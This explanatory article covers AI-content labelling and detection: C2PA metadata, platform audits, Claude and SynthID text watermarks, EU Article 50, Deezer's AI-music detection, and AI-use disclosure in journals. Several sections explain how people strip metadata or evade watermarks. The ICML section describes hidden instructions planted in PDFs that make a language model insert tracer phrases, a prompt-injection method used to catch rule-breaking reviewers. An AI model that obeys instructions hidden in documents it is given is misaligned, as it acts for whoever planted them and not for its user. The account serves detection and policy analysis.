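Suppose a seller generates an image of a heron with a commercial AI service and posts it on a social network to advertise her stall. An AI label will inform viewers only if the generator adds a mark, the mark is still in the file when she uploads it, the platform checks for the mark and displays a label, and viewers notice the label.

Many large AI companies use Content Credentials, a metadata standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). When a tool generates a picture, it writes a short list of statements, such as which company's software made the picture and that it used generative AI. It then computes a hash, a short code that changes if the picture changes, and signs the statements and the hash with a private key. Anyone can check the signature against the company's public certificate and recompute the hash. The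 check fails if someone has altered the picture or the statements. Nobody without the key can forge a statement from the company.

The signature protects what the metadata contains, but it doesn't keep the metadata attached to the picture. A person or a website can delete the whole block and leave an ordinary picture with no sign that anything is missing. Taking a screenshot or printing the heron on paper has the same effect.

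For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora, checked that it carried Content Credentials metadata, and posted it on eight platforms with the default settings. All eight stripped the metadata. Only YouTube told viewers anything, in a description they had to click to open, and it called the clip "Altered or synthetic content" without mentioning AI. The test used a single clip, but several of the platforms belong to companies that help run the coalition behind the standard.

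Some files never get a mark. The version of Sora for software developers did not add the metadata or visible logo that ordinary users' clips carried, so anyone who built an app on it could produce unmarked video.

When a platform finds no mark, it can ask the uploader or run a detector. YouTube has long asked creators to declare realistic AI content, and in 2026 it began adding labels itself, whether or not the creator had declared anything. The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos* reports that a label doesn't lower a video's ranking or stop it earning money. This removes one reason for creators to lie, but viewers may still think less of a labelled video.

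A platform that uses a detector to label AI content will sometimes mislabel human work, as YouTube did with the stop-motion film *Tiny Grandma*. YPulse's *Creators are stressed about incorrect AI content labels* (2026) describes complaints about similar mistakes on several platforms from people who pride themselves on not using AI. Reading signed metadata avoids most of these mistakes, because a human-made file has none unless somebody has put it through an AI tool.

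### What Indicator's audits found

Indicator, a publication about online deception, has twice tested the whole chain from AI tool to platform label. For a test reported in October 2025, it published 516 posts of AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content made with their own generators. TikTok labelled only videos made with its in-app tool. Pinterest did best, labelling 55%.

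In March 2026 Indicator posted more than 200 new images and videos that it had made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Every platform except Instagram had improved. The table combines Indicator's results with an analysis by the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which maintains a metadata standard for news photographs.

| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | Which tools' output it recognised |
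| --- | --- | --- |
| LinkedIn | 67% | All of Google's and OpenAI's, none of Meta's |
| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI's and Meta's, but not Google's |
| YouTube | About half | All of OpenAI's, but not Meta's |
| TikTok | About a third | Not Meta's |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images | Some of Meta's |

Google, Meta and OpenAI use the same vocabulary to label a picture as AI-generated, but they store the label differently. OpenAI and Google put it in a C2PA block, though they follow different versions of the specification. Meta puts it in ordinary photo metadata. LinkedIn reads C2PA blocks and ignores ordinary metadata. Pinterest reads both, but can't interpret Google's more complicated block. If each company's tools supplied about a third of the test files, a platform that could read the marks of two of the three companies would score 67%, which may fully explain the winning result.

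Instagram seems to read only the ordinary metadata, so it would miss everything from Google and OpenAI. If Meta, which owns Instagram, supplied about a third of the 105 pictures, Instagram must also have missed some of those.

Most of these faults look fixable. IPTC recommends that every generator write the declaration in both places, and its managing director, Brendan Quinn, told Indicator that platforms had the talent to adopt C2PA "tomorrow" if they made it a priority. But Indicator's test was easy, because it posted files from well-known tools and wasn't trying to hide anything. A seller who wants to pass off a generated picture of a heron as a drawing can delete the metadata in seconds, leaving even a platform that reads every format perfectly with no metadata to read.

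### How a secret key can reveal what the work doesn't

A watermark is harder to remove because it is part of the work. Someone with a secret key can also detect it even when people can't otherwise tell an AI work from a human one.

Anthropic's Claude now puts a watermark in its text. A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next word a probability. Software normally picks the next word at random, weighted by these probabilities. Claude's watermark uses a secret key to steer the choice between equally natural words, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Explains How Claude's New Text Watermark Works*. A word with a 70% chance still comes up about 70% of the time, according to Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work*. Where only one wording is possible, as in the title of a particular book, the choice provides no evidence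 of a watermark.

Suppose, to simplify, that a passage has 100 places where "start" and "begin", or a similar pair, would work equally well. The AI tool uses a key to choose one word at each place. Each word still appears about half the time, so the choices look random to anyone without the key. Anyone with the key can count how many words match its pattern. Unedited text from the tool would match at all 100 places, while text a person wrote alone would match at about 50 by chance.

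Now suppose an editor rewrites 40 of those places without knowing the key. About 20 of them will still match by luck, which makes about 80 matches in all. A human passage would reach 80 or more less than once in a billion times. If the passage has only 20 such places and the editor rewrites the same proportion, about 16 will match, and a human passage would do at least that well about once in 170 times. That is far too often for an accusation. (Anthropic hasn't published Claude's scoring thresholds, and real text offers few pairs as evenly balanced as these.)

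This is consistent with the limit that Sadasivan and colleagues proved, which depends on the total variation distance between human and AI text. That distance could be zero, and a well-designed watermark adds practically nothing to it for someone who has only the text. The key holder, however, examines the text together with the key. Watermarked AI text depends on the key and human text doesn't, so the two can be almost completely separable to the key holder even when the texts alone are identically distributed.

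The key also makes false positives easier to control. An ordinary detector's error rate varies with the kind of text, but someone who writes without the key matches it only by chance, whether the text is fiction, a legal letter or a second-language essay. The key holder can therefore calculate the risk of a false positive, and errors shouldn't fall repeatedly on the same writer the way they can with an ordinary detector. United Nations University similarly notes that a person would have to reproduce a fairly specific statistical pattern by accident, not merely write like an AI.

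But a correct watermark match doesn't show who wrote the text. Anthropic warns that the mark may appear when Claude only proofread, formatted or translated a person's work, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). Quoting Claude can also carry the watermark into another document, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026). If a seller declares that she used no AI on her poem, the mark is therefore good evidence against her, but it is weak evidence against a claim that she wrote it. Anyone drafting a declaration to be enforced partly with watermarks should ask whether AI was used at all and leave room to explain how.

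CEPA, a policy think tank, gives the example of an analyst who isn't a native English speaker. She spends a week on the research and the argument, then asks a model to make the prose sound natural. The model may choose every word in the final version, and the watermark would look the same as if the model had written the whole piece from one prompt.

Google uses a similar method, SynthID, in its Gemini models. CEPA reports that Google tested it on almost 20 million responses, and users rated the marked answers as highly as the unmarked ones. Other companies therefore have little reason to reject such marks over concerns about writing quality.

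### How a seller can avoid the mark

The simplest way to remove a text watermark is to have the text rephrased by another model that doesn't add one. Raschka, in *Claude text watermarking*, points out that this may make the writing worse, because someone who doesn't know which words carry the pattern has to change a lot of them. Lower quality matters more to a novelist than to someone selling product descriptions. A short poem or an Etsy listing may have no usable mark, because the European code of practice on marking excludes text of under 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words.

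A seller can also avoid marking altogether by using an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public. Raschka describes Claude's watermark as something the software adds while generating text, without retraining the model, so it depends on whoever runs the model. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer controls the software that picks the words and can leave the watermark out.

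Open-weight models are close to the best commercial ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that the strongest, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models on benchmark scores, and that the strongest American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. A writer who wants unmarked text therefore gives up only a few months of progress. These figures are for language models, and free image generators may be closer or further behind. But the seller only needs a generator that can draw a convincing heron.

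Even where a mark exists, the person who needs to check it may not be able to, because only a key holder can run the test. According to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Anthropic offers its detector to regulators, law enforcement, the media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and European civil society groups, and to selected businesses checking their own output. The organiser of a fair isn't obviously on that list, though Anthropic plans to widen access. Caution is sensible, because a seller with unlimited access could keep editing a text until the detector stopped finding the mark.

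Each company also has its own key, so an organiser might have to ask several companies about a suspicious poem. In August 2026 Indicator looked for detectors from thirteen companies, found six, and fooled all but one of those.

When someone finds a mark, it is much better evidence than an ordinary detector's score. In the earlier example of a fair that receives 1,000 prints, 100 of them AI-made, suppose that sellers made 60 of those 100 with tools that embed a mark and that the mark survives printing in half of them. The organisers would find 30 AI prints and accuse almost nobody wrongly, whereas the best possible detector in that example found 6 and wrongly accused 9 people. The other 970 prints would still include 70 AI ones. The chance that an unmarked print is AI-made would fall only from 10% to about 7%, so a clean scan is a poor basis for a badge that reads "human-made". Once sellers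 hear about the scans, dishonest ones can switch tools, so the scans would then catch mainly careless sellers.

### What Article 50 requires

Toolmakers added marks voluntarily for several years, and the European Union now requires them to. Article 50 of the EU AI Act sets separate transparency duties for providers, who develop AI systems and offer them under their own name, and deployers, who use them professionally.

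Providers whose systems generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a form that software can read and make it detectable as AI-generated. Their methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as technically feasible, taking into account cost and the state of the art. Providers must also make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot, unless this is obvious. These duties apply to companies outside the EU if people use their systems' output in the EU.

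Deployers must visibly disclose deep fakes, which are AI-generated or altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. They must do the same for AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. A deployer can't rely on the provider's invisible mark, because readers and viewers must be able to see the disclosure without special tools.

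The duty to mark doesn't apply to standard editing or to changes that don't substantially alter the user's input. In guidelines published on 20 July, the European Commission (2026) lists spelling correction, translation and minor colour changes as examples. Inserting objects that change the substance of a picture requires a mark. A scanned ink drawing of a heron therefore needs no mark if the artist only corrected its colours with AI, but probably needs one if AI added reeds and water. This answers part of the question about minor help that the draft code left open. The exemption doesn't forbid marking, however, and Claude's watermark can appear after proofreading alone, so an organiser who treats every mark as proof of generation would be stricter than the law.

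The stallholder is a deployer because she sells prints regularly, and the guidelines count any activity that brings regular economic benefit as professional. Someone who generates pictures purely for private purposes is not a deployer, even if the pictures are deep fakes posted on social media. Whether the stallholder has to label her heron picture depends on whether it is a deep fake.

If the picture looks like a wildlife photograph and she sells it as one, it is probably a deep fake, because herons exist and buyers would take the image as a record of a real bird. An image in the style of an ink drawing is a harder case. The guidelines define authenticity partly by whether content is what it purports to be "in terms of its source or creation process", and an AI image that looks hand-drawn arguably isn't. They also give AI music in an existing artist's style as an example of a deep fake.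 But they don't count an AI cartoon of an existing picture of a historical event as one, and most people wouldn't take an ink heron as a record of anything, so it probably falls outside the disclosure duty. If a court decided otherwise, the seller could use the lighter rule for evidently artistic work, which allows any suitable disclosure that doesn't hamper the display or enjoyment of the work.

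Text gets even wider exemptions. AI-generated fantasy novels need no label, because they don't inform the public on matters of public interest. AI-written news needs none if a person has reviewed its substance, including checking the facts, and someone holds editorial responsibility. A spelling check doesn't count as review. A self-published AI book on climate change that no competent person reviewed does need a label. These rules make sense as protection against misinformation, but they give little help to readers who want to know who wrote something, because a newspaper may lawfully publish an entirely AI-written article without a label.

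The law also does little to make platforms read marks or show labels, the failure that Indicator measured. A platform that only hosts other people's content isn't a deployer. The guidelines strongly encourage it to preserve marks and help people detect AI content, but Article 50 doesn't oblige it to. The Next Web's report on YouTube overstated the Act by describing it as requiring platforms to label. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, obliges the very largest platforms to reduce systemic risks, and lists prominent markings on deceptive images as one measure. That could push YouTube or TikTok to label a fake speech by a politician, but it is unlikely to do much about content that poses no such risk, such as an AI-generated heron.

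### Dates, fines and the code of practice

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. An amending law published in July, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) summarises, gave providers of AI systems already on the market until 2 December to meet the rules on marking and detection. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations* (2026) confirms both dates, and Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) noted on 2 December that the extra time had run out. Providers don't have to mark anything their systems generated before 2 August. However, an article on a matter of public interest that was generated in July but published in September does need a label unless an exemption applies.

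A seller with an unmarked picture can therefore say, perhaps truthfully, that it came from a version of a tool made before the duty began. This excuse doesn't help her if she declared that she drew the picture, but it means that for years to come organisers can't treat a missing mark as a sign of tampering.

The maximum fine for a breach is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized businesses, it is whichever is lower. A large AI company that doesn't mark its output could be fined millions, but an illustrator with a turnover of €50,000 who fails to disclose a deep fake risks at most €1,500. Lying was worth roughly that much to the seller in the earlier example, so the fine would deter her only if she was almost certain to be caught. A small trader risks far more under the UK's consumer law, which has a £300,000 ceiling.

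National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement, and anyone who believes the law has been breached may complain to them. They can test a provider's system directly by generating pictures and looking for the marks. They have no such test for a deployer who generates a picture with an unmarked tool and hides that it is AI-generated. The law is therefore much easier to enforce against companies that make generators than against people who use them.

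Under the guidelines, providers also shouldn't use marking and detection to process information about who created the content. A mark can show that a particular company's tool produced the heron, but it shouldn't show whose account was used. This is a reasonable protection for journalists and political satirists, and it usually doesn't hinder the organiser of a fair, because the mark is enough to contradict a seller who claims that no AI was involved. The seller could still argue that someone else put her drawing through an AI tool and that the organiser scanned that copy, but she can settle this by producing the original.

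Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in June 2026. The code calls for at least two layers of marking where necessary, such as metadata and a watermark, on the grounds that no single technique meets all the legal requirements, according to Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026). Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* explains that the marks should survive common operations such as screenshots, and that providers' terms of use should forbid users to remove them. About 190 companies have committed to the code, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text*. The final version also offers deployers an optional EU icon in three variants.

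Article 50 requires providers of AI systems, including free and open-source ones, to mark their output, but it does not require this of developers who release only a model. The Commission just encourages those developers to build marking in. For example, a company that offers Europeans an app built on an open-weight image model must mark the app's pictures. A seller who downloads the same model and runs it with her own software gets unmarked pictures, and no one who supplied the model has broken Article 50.

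### California, China and New York

Other governments assign these duties differently. California's AI Transparency Act, as CEPA summarises it, requires large providers to offer detection tools and to embed disclosures of origin in AI-generated images, video and audio, but not text. An amendment signed in October 2025 will also require large platforms, from January 2027, to show users any provenance information a file contains, a step that Article 50 leaves out. China requires both visible and hidden labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Since September 2025 its platforms have also had to check uploads for hidden labels, and to warn viewers that content may be AI-generated when the uploader declares it or the platform suspects it. New York's law is much narrower. Since June 2026 advertisers have had to disclose when they know that an advertisement contains a "synthetic performer",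 an AI-generated figure that passes for a human performer. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. None of these laws clearly requires an American seller to tell a buyer in New York that software generated a heron, so that requirement would still have to come from consumer law.

### How Deezer labels music

Streaming services must decide how to treat songs whose makers may have used an AI tool that adds no mark, or removed the mark. Deezer runs its own detector on the music it receives, labels the tracks it identifies as fully AI-generated and keeps them out of its recommendations. Spotify, the largest service, has so far relied more on declarations. In September 2025 it announced that it would display AI credits that artists submit through their labels or distributors, using a standard from the industry body DDEX.

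Artists' declarations can be more informative than Deezer's detector-based label, which covers tracks that are AI-generated from start to finish. The DDEX credits can separate AI vocals from AI instruments or post-production, and only the musician knows for certain which of these apply. But an uploader who has generated 5,000 songs to collect royalties has no reason to declare any of them, so a service that relied only on declarations would mostly label the work of honest artists. Deezer's label doesn't need the uploader's cooperation, but its detector has to keep up with new music generators, and tests of other music detectors have found weaknesses there.

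In October 2026, Deezer described a switch that lets listeners filter out AI music and reported that it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks accounted for only 1 to 3% of streams, and in 2025 up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent. If that share still holds, genuine plays of these tracks could be as low as 0.15 to 0.45% of all streams on Deezer.

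These figures all depend on Deezer's own systems. Deezer counts any AI song its detector misses as human music, so the true number of AI uploads is probably higher. The detector may also be more likely to miss AI songs that listeners like. Still, the gap between uploads and listening is too large for modest errors to explain.

The fraud works because streaming services generally divide royalties according to plays. Someone uploads a large number of songs and uses automated accounts to play them. Suppose an uploader has 5,000 songs and each gets 20 plays a day, which would look unremarkable for any one song. That makes 100,000 plays a day. If they come from 500 accounts, each account plays 200 songs a day, which is ten hours of music at three minutes a song.

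The service can see that pattern without analysing the sound, so this evidence will remain available even if AI music becomes indistinguishable from human music. It can compare listening hours, the overlap between the accounts that play one uploader's songs, and the payment details behind those accounts. It can also withhold royalties without proving how anyone made the songs, which removes the profit that most commonly motivates people to upload thousands of them.

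Fraud detection shows that the listeners are fake, not that the music is AI-generated, since a human composer can hire automated accounts too. If a flagged uploader has an implausibly large catalogue, the service has good reason to look closer, for example by asking for the recording sessions behind ten songs picked at random. Someone who releases one generated album a year under a human name, finds real fans and never declares the AI leaves no such pattern. If Deezer's detector also misses the album, neither the sound nor the listening data will reveal that it was generated.

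## Compliance with disclosure rules in scholarly publishing

Academic journals mostly rely on authors to disclose AI use, whereas Deezer runs a detector because it can't rely on uploaders to declare AI music. Many journals have required disclosure since 2023, but editors seldom check what authors report. Researchers can estimate how often authors comply because published papers are easy to collect in bulk.

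### 76 disclosures in 75,000 papers

He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, looked up the AI policies of 5,114 highly cited journals in January 2025. About 70% had one. Of these, 3,556 required disclosure, 27 banned AI, and 2 allowed it without disclosure. They then estimated AI use in the abstracts of 5.2 million papers that the 5,114 journals published between January 2021 and June 2025. Estimated use rose sharply from 2023, and they found no significant difference in growth between journals with and without a policy.

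Their estimate comes from groups of papers, not single ones. It relies on how often each adjective appears in human abstracts and in AI ones:

observed frequency = (1 − α) × human frequency + α × AI frequency

Here α is the AI share of the group, and a program finds the α that best fits all the adjectives together. Suppose, using invented figures, that "pivotal" makes up 1 in 1,000 adjectives in human abstracts and 11 in 1,000 in AI ones. If it makes up 2 in 1,000 adjectives in a month's abstracts, the estimate of α from that word alone is 10%. The method doesn't single out any author, but it also can't distinguish an abstract that ChatGPT wrote from one that it polished.

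The comparison between journals is weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. He and Bu didn't know when each journal adopted its policy, so the group with policies includes papers published before their journal had one. Disclosure rules also don't require authors to use less AI, so rising use doesn't show that the rules failed. The number of authors who disclose their AI use is a better test.

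He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76, or 0.1%, disclosed AI help with the writing. The disclosure rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% two years later, when estimated AI use was still about 40 times higher. He and Bu suggest that policies may be prompting some researchers to disclose, but as *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) points out, their analysis doesn't establish that the policies caused the rise.

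Most of the 75,172 papers may have had nothing to disclose, so the 0.1% does not measure dishonesty. Some authors used no AI, some published in journals without a rule, and some used it only in ways the rules exempt. For example, the American Association for Cancer Research's *Abstract Submission Guidelines* (2025) let authors revise or translate their own meeting abstracts with AI, and require a sentence of disclosure only when AI produces new material. An author who fails to disclose AI use because they never read the policy has broken it without lying.

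Compliance must still have been poor. Even if one paper in twenty involved AI use that the journal wanted disclosed, that would be about 3,760 papers, and 76 disclosures would cover 2% of them.

### How the journal asks

Cokyasar (2026), in *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants*, found a much higher disclosure rate than He and Bu did. In a random sample of engineering articles, 3.7% of those from 2025 carried a statement that the authors had used AI on the text. Elsevier, which asks authors to put a separate declaration about AI in the manuscript, accounted for 79 of the 98 statements. Its rate was 7.0%, compared with 2.2% at MDPI, 1.4% at Wiley and none at the American Chemical Society. Cokyasar thinks He and Bu found so few disclosures partly because they downloaded mostly open-access papers, whereas the engineering sample included subscription articles,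 many of them Elsevier's.

Authors can overlook a policy on a journal's website, but they have to answer a required question on the submission form. The 13 journals of the JAMA Network, a group of American medical journals, have required an answer about AI use since 2023. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* (Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues) reports that authors declared AI use for 2.7% of 82,829 manuscripts, with the share rising from 1.6% in September 2023 to 4.2% in May 2025. *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 5.7% among 25,114 manuscripts at the BMJ Group's journals, whereas earlier studies had put use between 28% and 76%. Surveys tend to ask about researchers' general habits and a submission form concerns one manuscript, so some gap would remain even if everyone were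 honest, but undisclosed use probably accounts for part of it.

Computer scientists disclose far more often. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found disclosure statements in 64% of the 19,525 submissions they examined from ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, and in 40% of the 3,216 papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing. ICLR had warned that it would reject papers with extensive undisclosed AI use. It also encouraged authors to give the disclosure its own section, while EMNLP let them put it in a checklist or the main text. But the conference's rules are not the only reason for the high rate, since these researchers build AI systems for a living and probably see less shame in using them.

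The content of the statements is less impressive. Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists which uses most needed disclosing. Generating synthetic data ranked highest, at 4.02 on a scale of 1 to 5, and polishing the text ranked near the bottom. Of the ICLR statements, 96.5% mentioned polishing and 2.1% mentioned synthetic data. Polishing is also much more common, so this doesn't prove that anyone hid anything. But 95 submissions from unrelated authors contained the same three-paragraph statement word for word, including an assurance that the model had no part in the research ideas or methods. Pangram classified the statement as AI-generated. It could be true of all 95 papers, but a reader learns very little from it about any one of them.

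Fear of stigma is a common explanation for why researchers don't disclose AI use, and Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) focused on it in its report on He and Bu. The fear may be partly misplaced, at least when AI does the reviewing. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) tested six AI reviewers on 150 ICLR submissions, changing only the statement about AI use. On average, the reviewers gave lower ratings when the statement credited AI with all the work, but ratings did not fall significantly when it disclosed help with writing or coding.

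### Declarations compared with detector results

Publishers can also run a detector on papers and compare its flags with what authors declared. Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, did this with Originality.ai for 7,251 articles that *JAMA Network Open* published between January 2022 and March 2025. They flagged an article if the detector estimated at least a 50% chance that it was more than 10% AI-generated. The share of flagged articles rose from 0% in January 2022 to 11.2% in March 2025.

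Only 15 of the 7,251 articles disclosed writing help from a language model, and the detector flagged 6 of those (40%). The other 9 may have contained too little AI text to pass the 10% mark, or the detector may have missed it. The 6 articles made up 3.1% of the 195 that the detector flagged. Some of the remaining 189 probably had nothing to disclose, since the detector flagged up to 2.2% of articles in some months before ChatGPT existed. If it wrongly flagged 1% of articles throughout, about 70 of the 195 flags were mistakes, and still only about 5% of the correctly flagged articles included a disclosure.

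Some declarations may stay in editors' files and never reach readers. Perlis and colleagues found that authors declared AI use for 4.1% of manuscripts submitted to *JAMA Network Open*, but only 0.2% of the published articles in Wolfrath and colleagues' sample contained a disclosure statement. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because they cover different periods and the journal's form also covers uses such as data analysis.

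The AACR ran the AI detector Pangram on 46,500 abstracts submitted to its ten journals. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale report that it flagged 0.22% of abstracts from before ChatGPT and 23% of those from 2024. Price (2025), in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*, reports that fewer than 25% of authors disclosed their AI use, even though the publisher required it. Evanko and Di Natale couldn't distinguish newly generated text from translation and editing. Because the disclosure rule exempts revision, they can't tell how many of the authors who didn't disclose AI use broke it.

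In economics, disclosure and detection overlap little. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the research assistant*, collected working papers from 24 series up to October 2026 and applied a detector trained on economics prose. Among papers issued after 2022, about one in eight flagged papers disclosed AI use, and the detector flagged only about one in seven disclosing papers. Dishonesty could explain the first figure, but not the second. Four in five of the disclosures that Fourie could classify concerned coding, data work, analysis or derivations, which leave no trace in the prose of an introduction. A journal that audited declarations with a text detector would therefore miss most of what these economists disclosed. Disclosure is also becoming more common, with about one paper in five disclosing AI use by the second half of 2026.

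### Reviewers who may only polish

Journals are stricter with peer reviewers, because reviewers handle confidential manuscripts and editors want the reviewers' own judgement. JAMA Network forbids reviewers to put any part of a manuscript or a review into a chatbot, and also asks them whether they used AI. Answering yes can mean admitting to a breach of the rules, and Science Editor (2025) reports that 0.7% of reviewers disclosed AI use between July 2023 and March 2025. When the AACR banned generative AI for reviewing in late 2023, Evanko and Di Natale counted 34 flagged reviews in a quarter, down from 46. They call this a drop of more than 50%, which those counts don't support. The number then rose again, and in 2024 Pangram flagged 4.8% of reviews.

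Many conferences instead let reviewers use AI to polish a review but not to write one. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested whether detectors can enforce this rule. They took 3,499 reviews written in 2017 or earlier and had language models polish them or write new reviews of the same papers, which gave them 50,156 reviews. The table shows the share of reviews that each detector labelled as AI-written. Except for the purely human reviews, the figures come from their harder set, which used newer models and varied prompts. Fast-DetectGPT is a free, open-source detector.

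| How the review came about | Pangram | GPTZero | Fast-DetectGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A person wrote it | 0% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| A person wrote it and AI polished it | 3.1% | 3.4% | 4.6% |
| AI expanded a person's key points | 92.6% | 89.4% | 63.1% |
| AI wrote it from the paper and the official guidelines | 97.0% | 96.0% | 72.1% |
| The same, with extra reviewing advice in the prompt | 99.3% | 95.8% | 68.2% |

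The reviewers in the second row followed the rule, yet the best detectors would wrongly flag about 3% of them. NeurIPS, the largest machine-learning conference, had more than 75,000 reviews in 2025. If reviewers had used a polishing tool on a third of them, that error rate would produce about 775 false accusations. The risk also depends on which model a reviewer uses. Pangram wrongly labelled 0.5% of the reviews polished by GPT-5 and 5.5% of those polished by Qwen, an open-weight Chinese model.

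Reviewers can unintentionally break a rule that allows AI only for polishing. Saha and colleagues found that models often added new criticisms when the reviewer attached the paper, left out an instruction to preserve the content, or set a word limit longer than the draft. Pangram labelled such reviews as AI-written more often, which was in a sense correct because the models had contributed some of the criticisms.

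A reviewer who reads the paper, notes the main objections and has a model write them up has done a good part of the job, but Pangram nearly always labels the resulting review as AI-written. Pangram's widely reported estimate that AI had fully written 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026 therefore probably includes many such cases, which matters for public claims about cheating.

A total ban is easier to enforce in one respect. Pangram labelled none of the purely human reviews as AI-written or mixed, so it would accuse almost nobody who had used no AI. But it classed 74.7% of the AI-polished reviews as human, so those violations would go undetected. GPTZero missed only 10.5% of the polished reviews but flagged 1% of the human ones. Conferences that want an enforceable rule are therefore pushed towards a stricter one than many of them would choose.

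A detector has more text to work with in a whole paper than in a review of about 350 words. The position-paper track of NeurIPS 2026 rejected 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total, because Pangram flagged a large share of their passages. The track also considered authors' declarations and submission patterns. If detection errors were independent across passages, an author who had used AI only to polish a paper would rarely see half its passages flagged, but errors within a paper may be related. Saha and colleagues don't think their figures settle the matter either way.

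### Hidden instructions at ICML 2026

ICML, another machine-learning conference, caught reviewers breaking its rules on language models in 2026 without judging their prose. It had two policies at once. Policy A banned language models, apart from incidental use in things like search engines and spelling checkers. Policy B let reviewers use one to understand the paper and polish the review, but not to assess the paper or draft the review. According to ICML, reviewers stated which policy they preferred, and authors could insist on Policy A for their own papers. Nobody who strongly preferred B was assigned to A, so everyone bound by the ban had agreed to it.

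The organisers then hid an instruction in the PDF of every submission. Human readers wouldn't see it, but it directed any language model given the file to include two particular phrases in the review. The organisers drew the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000, so the chance of any given pair was less than one in ten billion.

In March, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) reported in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that the test had detected language model use in 795 reviews by 506 reviewers under Policy A. That was about 1% of all reviews at the conference, and the share among Policy A reviews must have been higher because the total also includes Policy B reviews. A person checked every flagged review in case the reviewer was only pointing out the hidden text.

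ICML deleted the 795 reviews and removed 51 reviewers from the pool because more than half of their reviews had failed the test. The heaviest penalty was the rejection of 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, on account of 398 people who were reviewing in return for having a paper of their own considered. (The first version of the announcement wrongly gave the number of these reviewers as 506.) The rejections will have hurt co-authors who had nothing to do with the reviews. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* allows the conference to give the names of people who broke its ethics rules to other conferences and journals that ask.

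ICML's phrases are evidence of conduct rather than style. They get into a review because somebody gave the paper to a model and used its output, which these reviewers had agreed not to do. A reviewer whose English resembles a chatbot's is no more likely than anyone else to use two random phrases. The method, which Rao, Kumar, Lakkaraju and Shah proposed in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (2025), controls the risk of false accusations without assuming anything about how human reviews read. ICML put the probability of wrongly flagging even one Policy A review across the whole conference at 0.0001. A detector with that error rate for each review would wrongly flag about four of 40,000 honest reviews.

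The test is useful mainly under Policy A. Under Policy B, reviewers may give the paper to a model, so the phrases could appear in a review that broke no rule. Even under Policy A, the test misses reviewers who write their own reviews and paste only that text into a chatbot for polishing, because the model never receives the PDF.

The test is also easy to evade, as Agarwal and colleagues admit, and information about it was public for almost the whole review period. A careful cheat can look for the hidden text, copy only the visible parts of the paper, or delete any odd phrase from the result. In trials shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. That rate will probably fall, because criminals use the same trick to hijack AI systems and the companies that build them want to stop it. A match will remain strong evidence, however,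 because a random pair of phrases will still be unlikely to appear by chance, whereas a classifier can start accusing the wrong people as writing habits change. ICML could therefore keep using the test for years as an inexpensive way to catch careless reviewers, though it would catch fewer of them over time.

The trick works only if the rule-maker supplies the material that people are tempted to give to an AI tool. A magazine that sends out its briefs as files could try it. It wouldn't work for a craft fair, because the organiser gives illustrators nothing to paste into an image generator.

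### The same text under different rules

ICML's ban was simple enough that one observation could prove a breach, but most rules are more complicated. In *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection*, published in September, Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia (2026) propose what should count as evidence under these other rules. They compare two reviewers. One writes a full assessment and asks a model to correct the English, which most conferences allow. The other breaks the rules by pasting a confidential manuscript into a public chatbot, but then writes the whole review unaided. A detector would be more likely to flag the first review.

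NeurIPS 2026 does not require authors to disclose routine language editing with AI, but ICLR 2026 does. The same edited paper, submitted without a disclosure statement, would comply with the rules at NeurIPS and break them at ICLR, so the text alone cannot show whether a paper complies.

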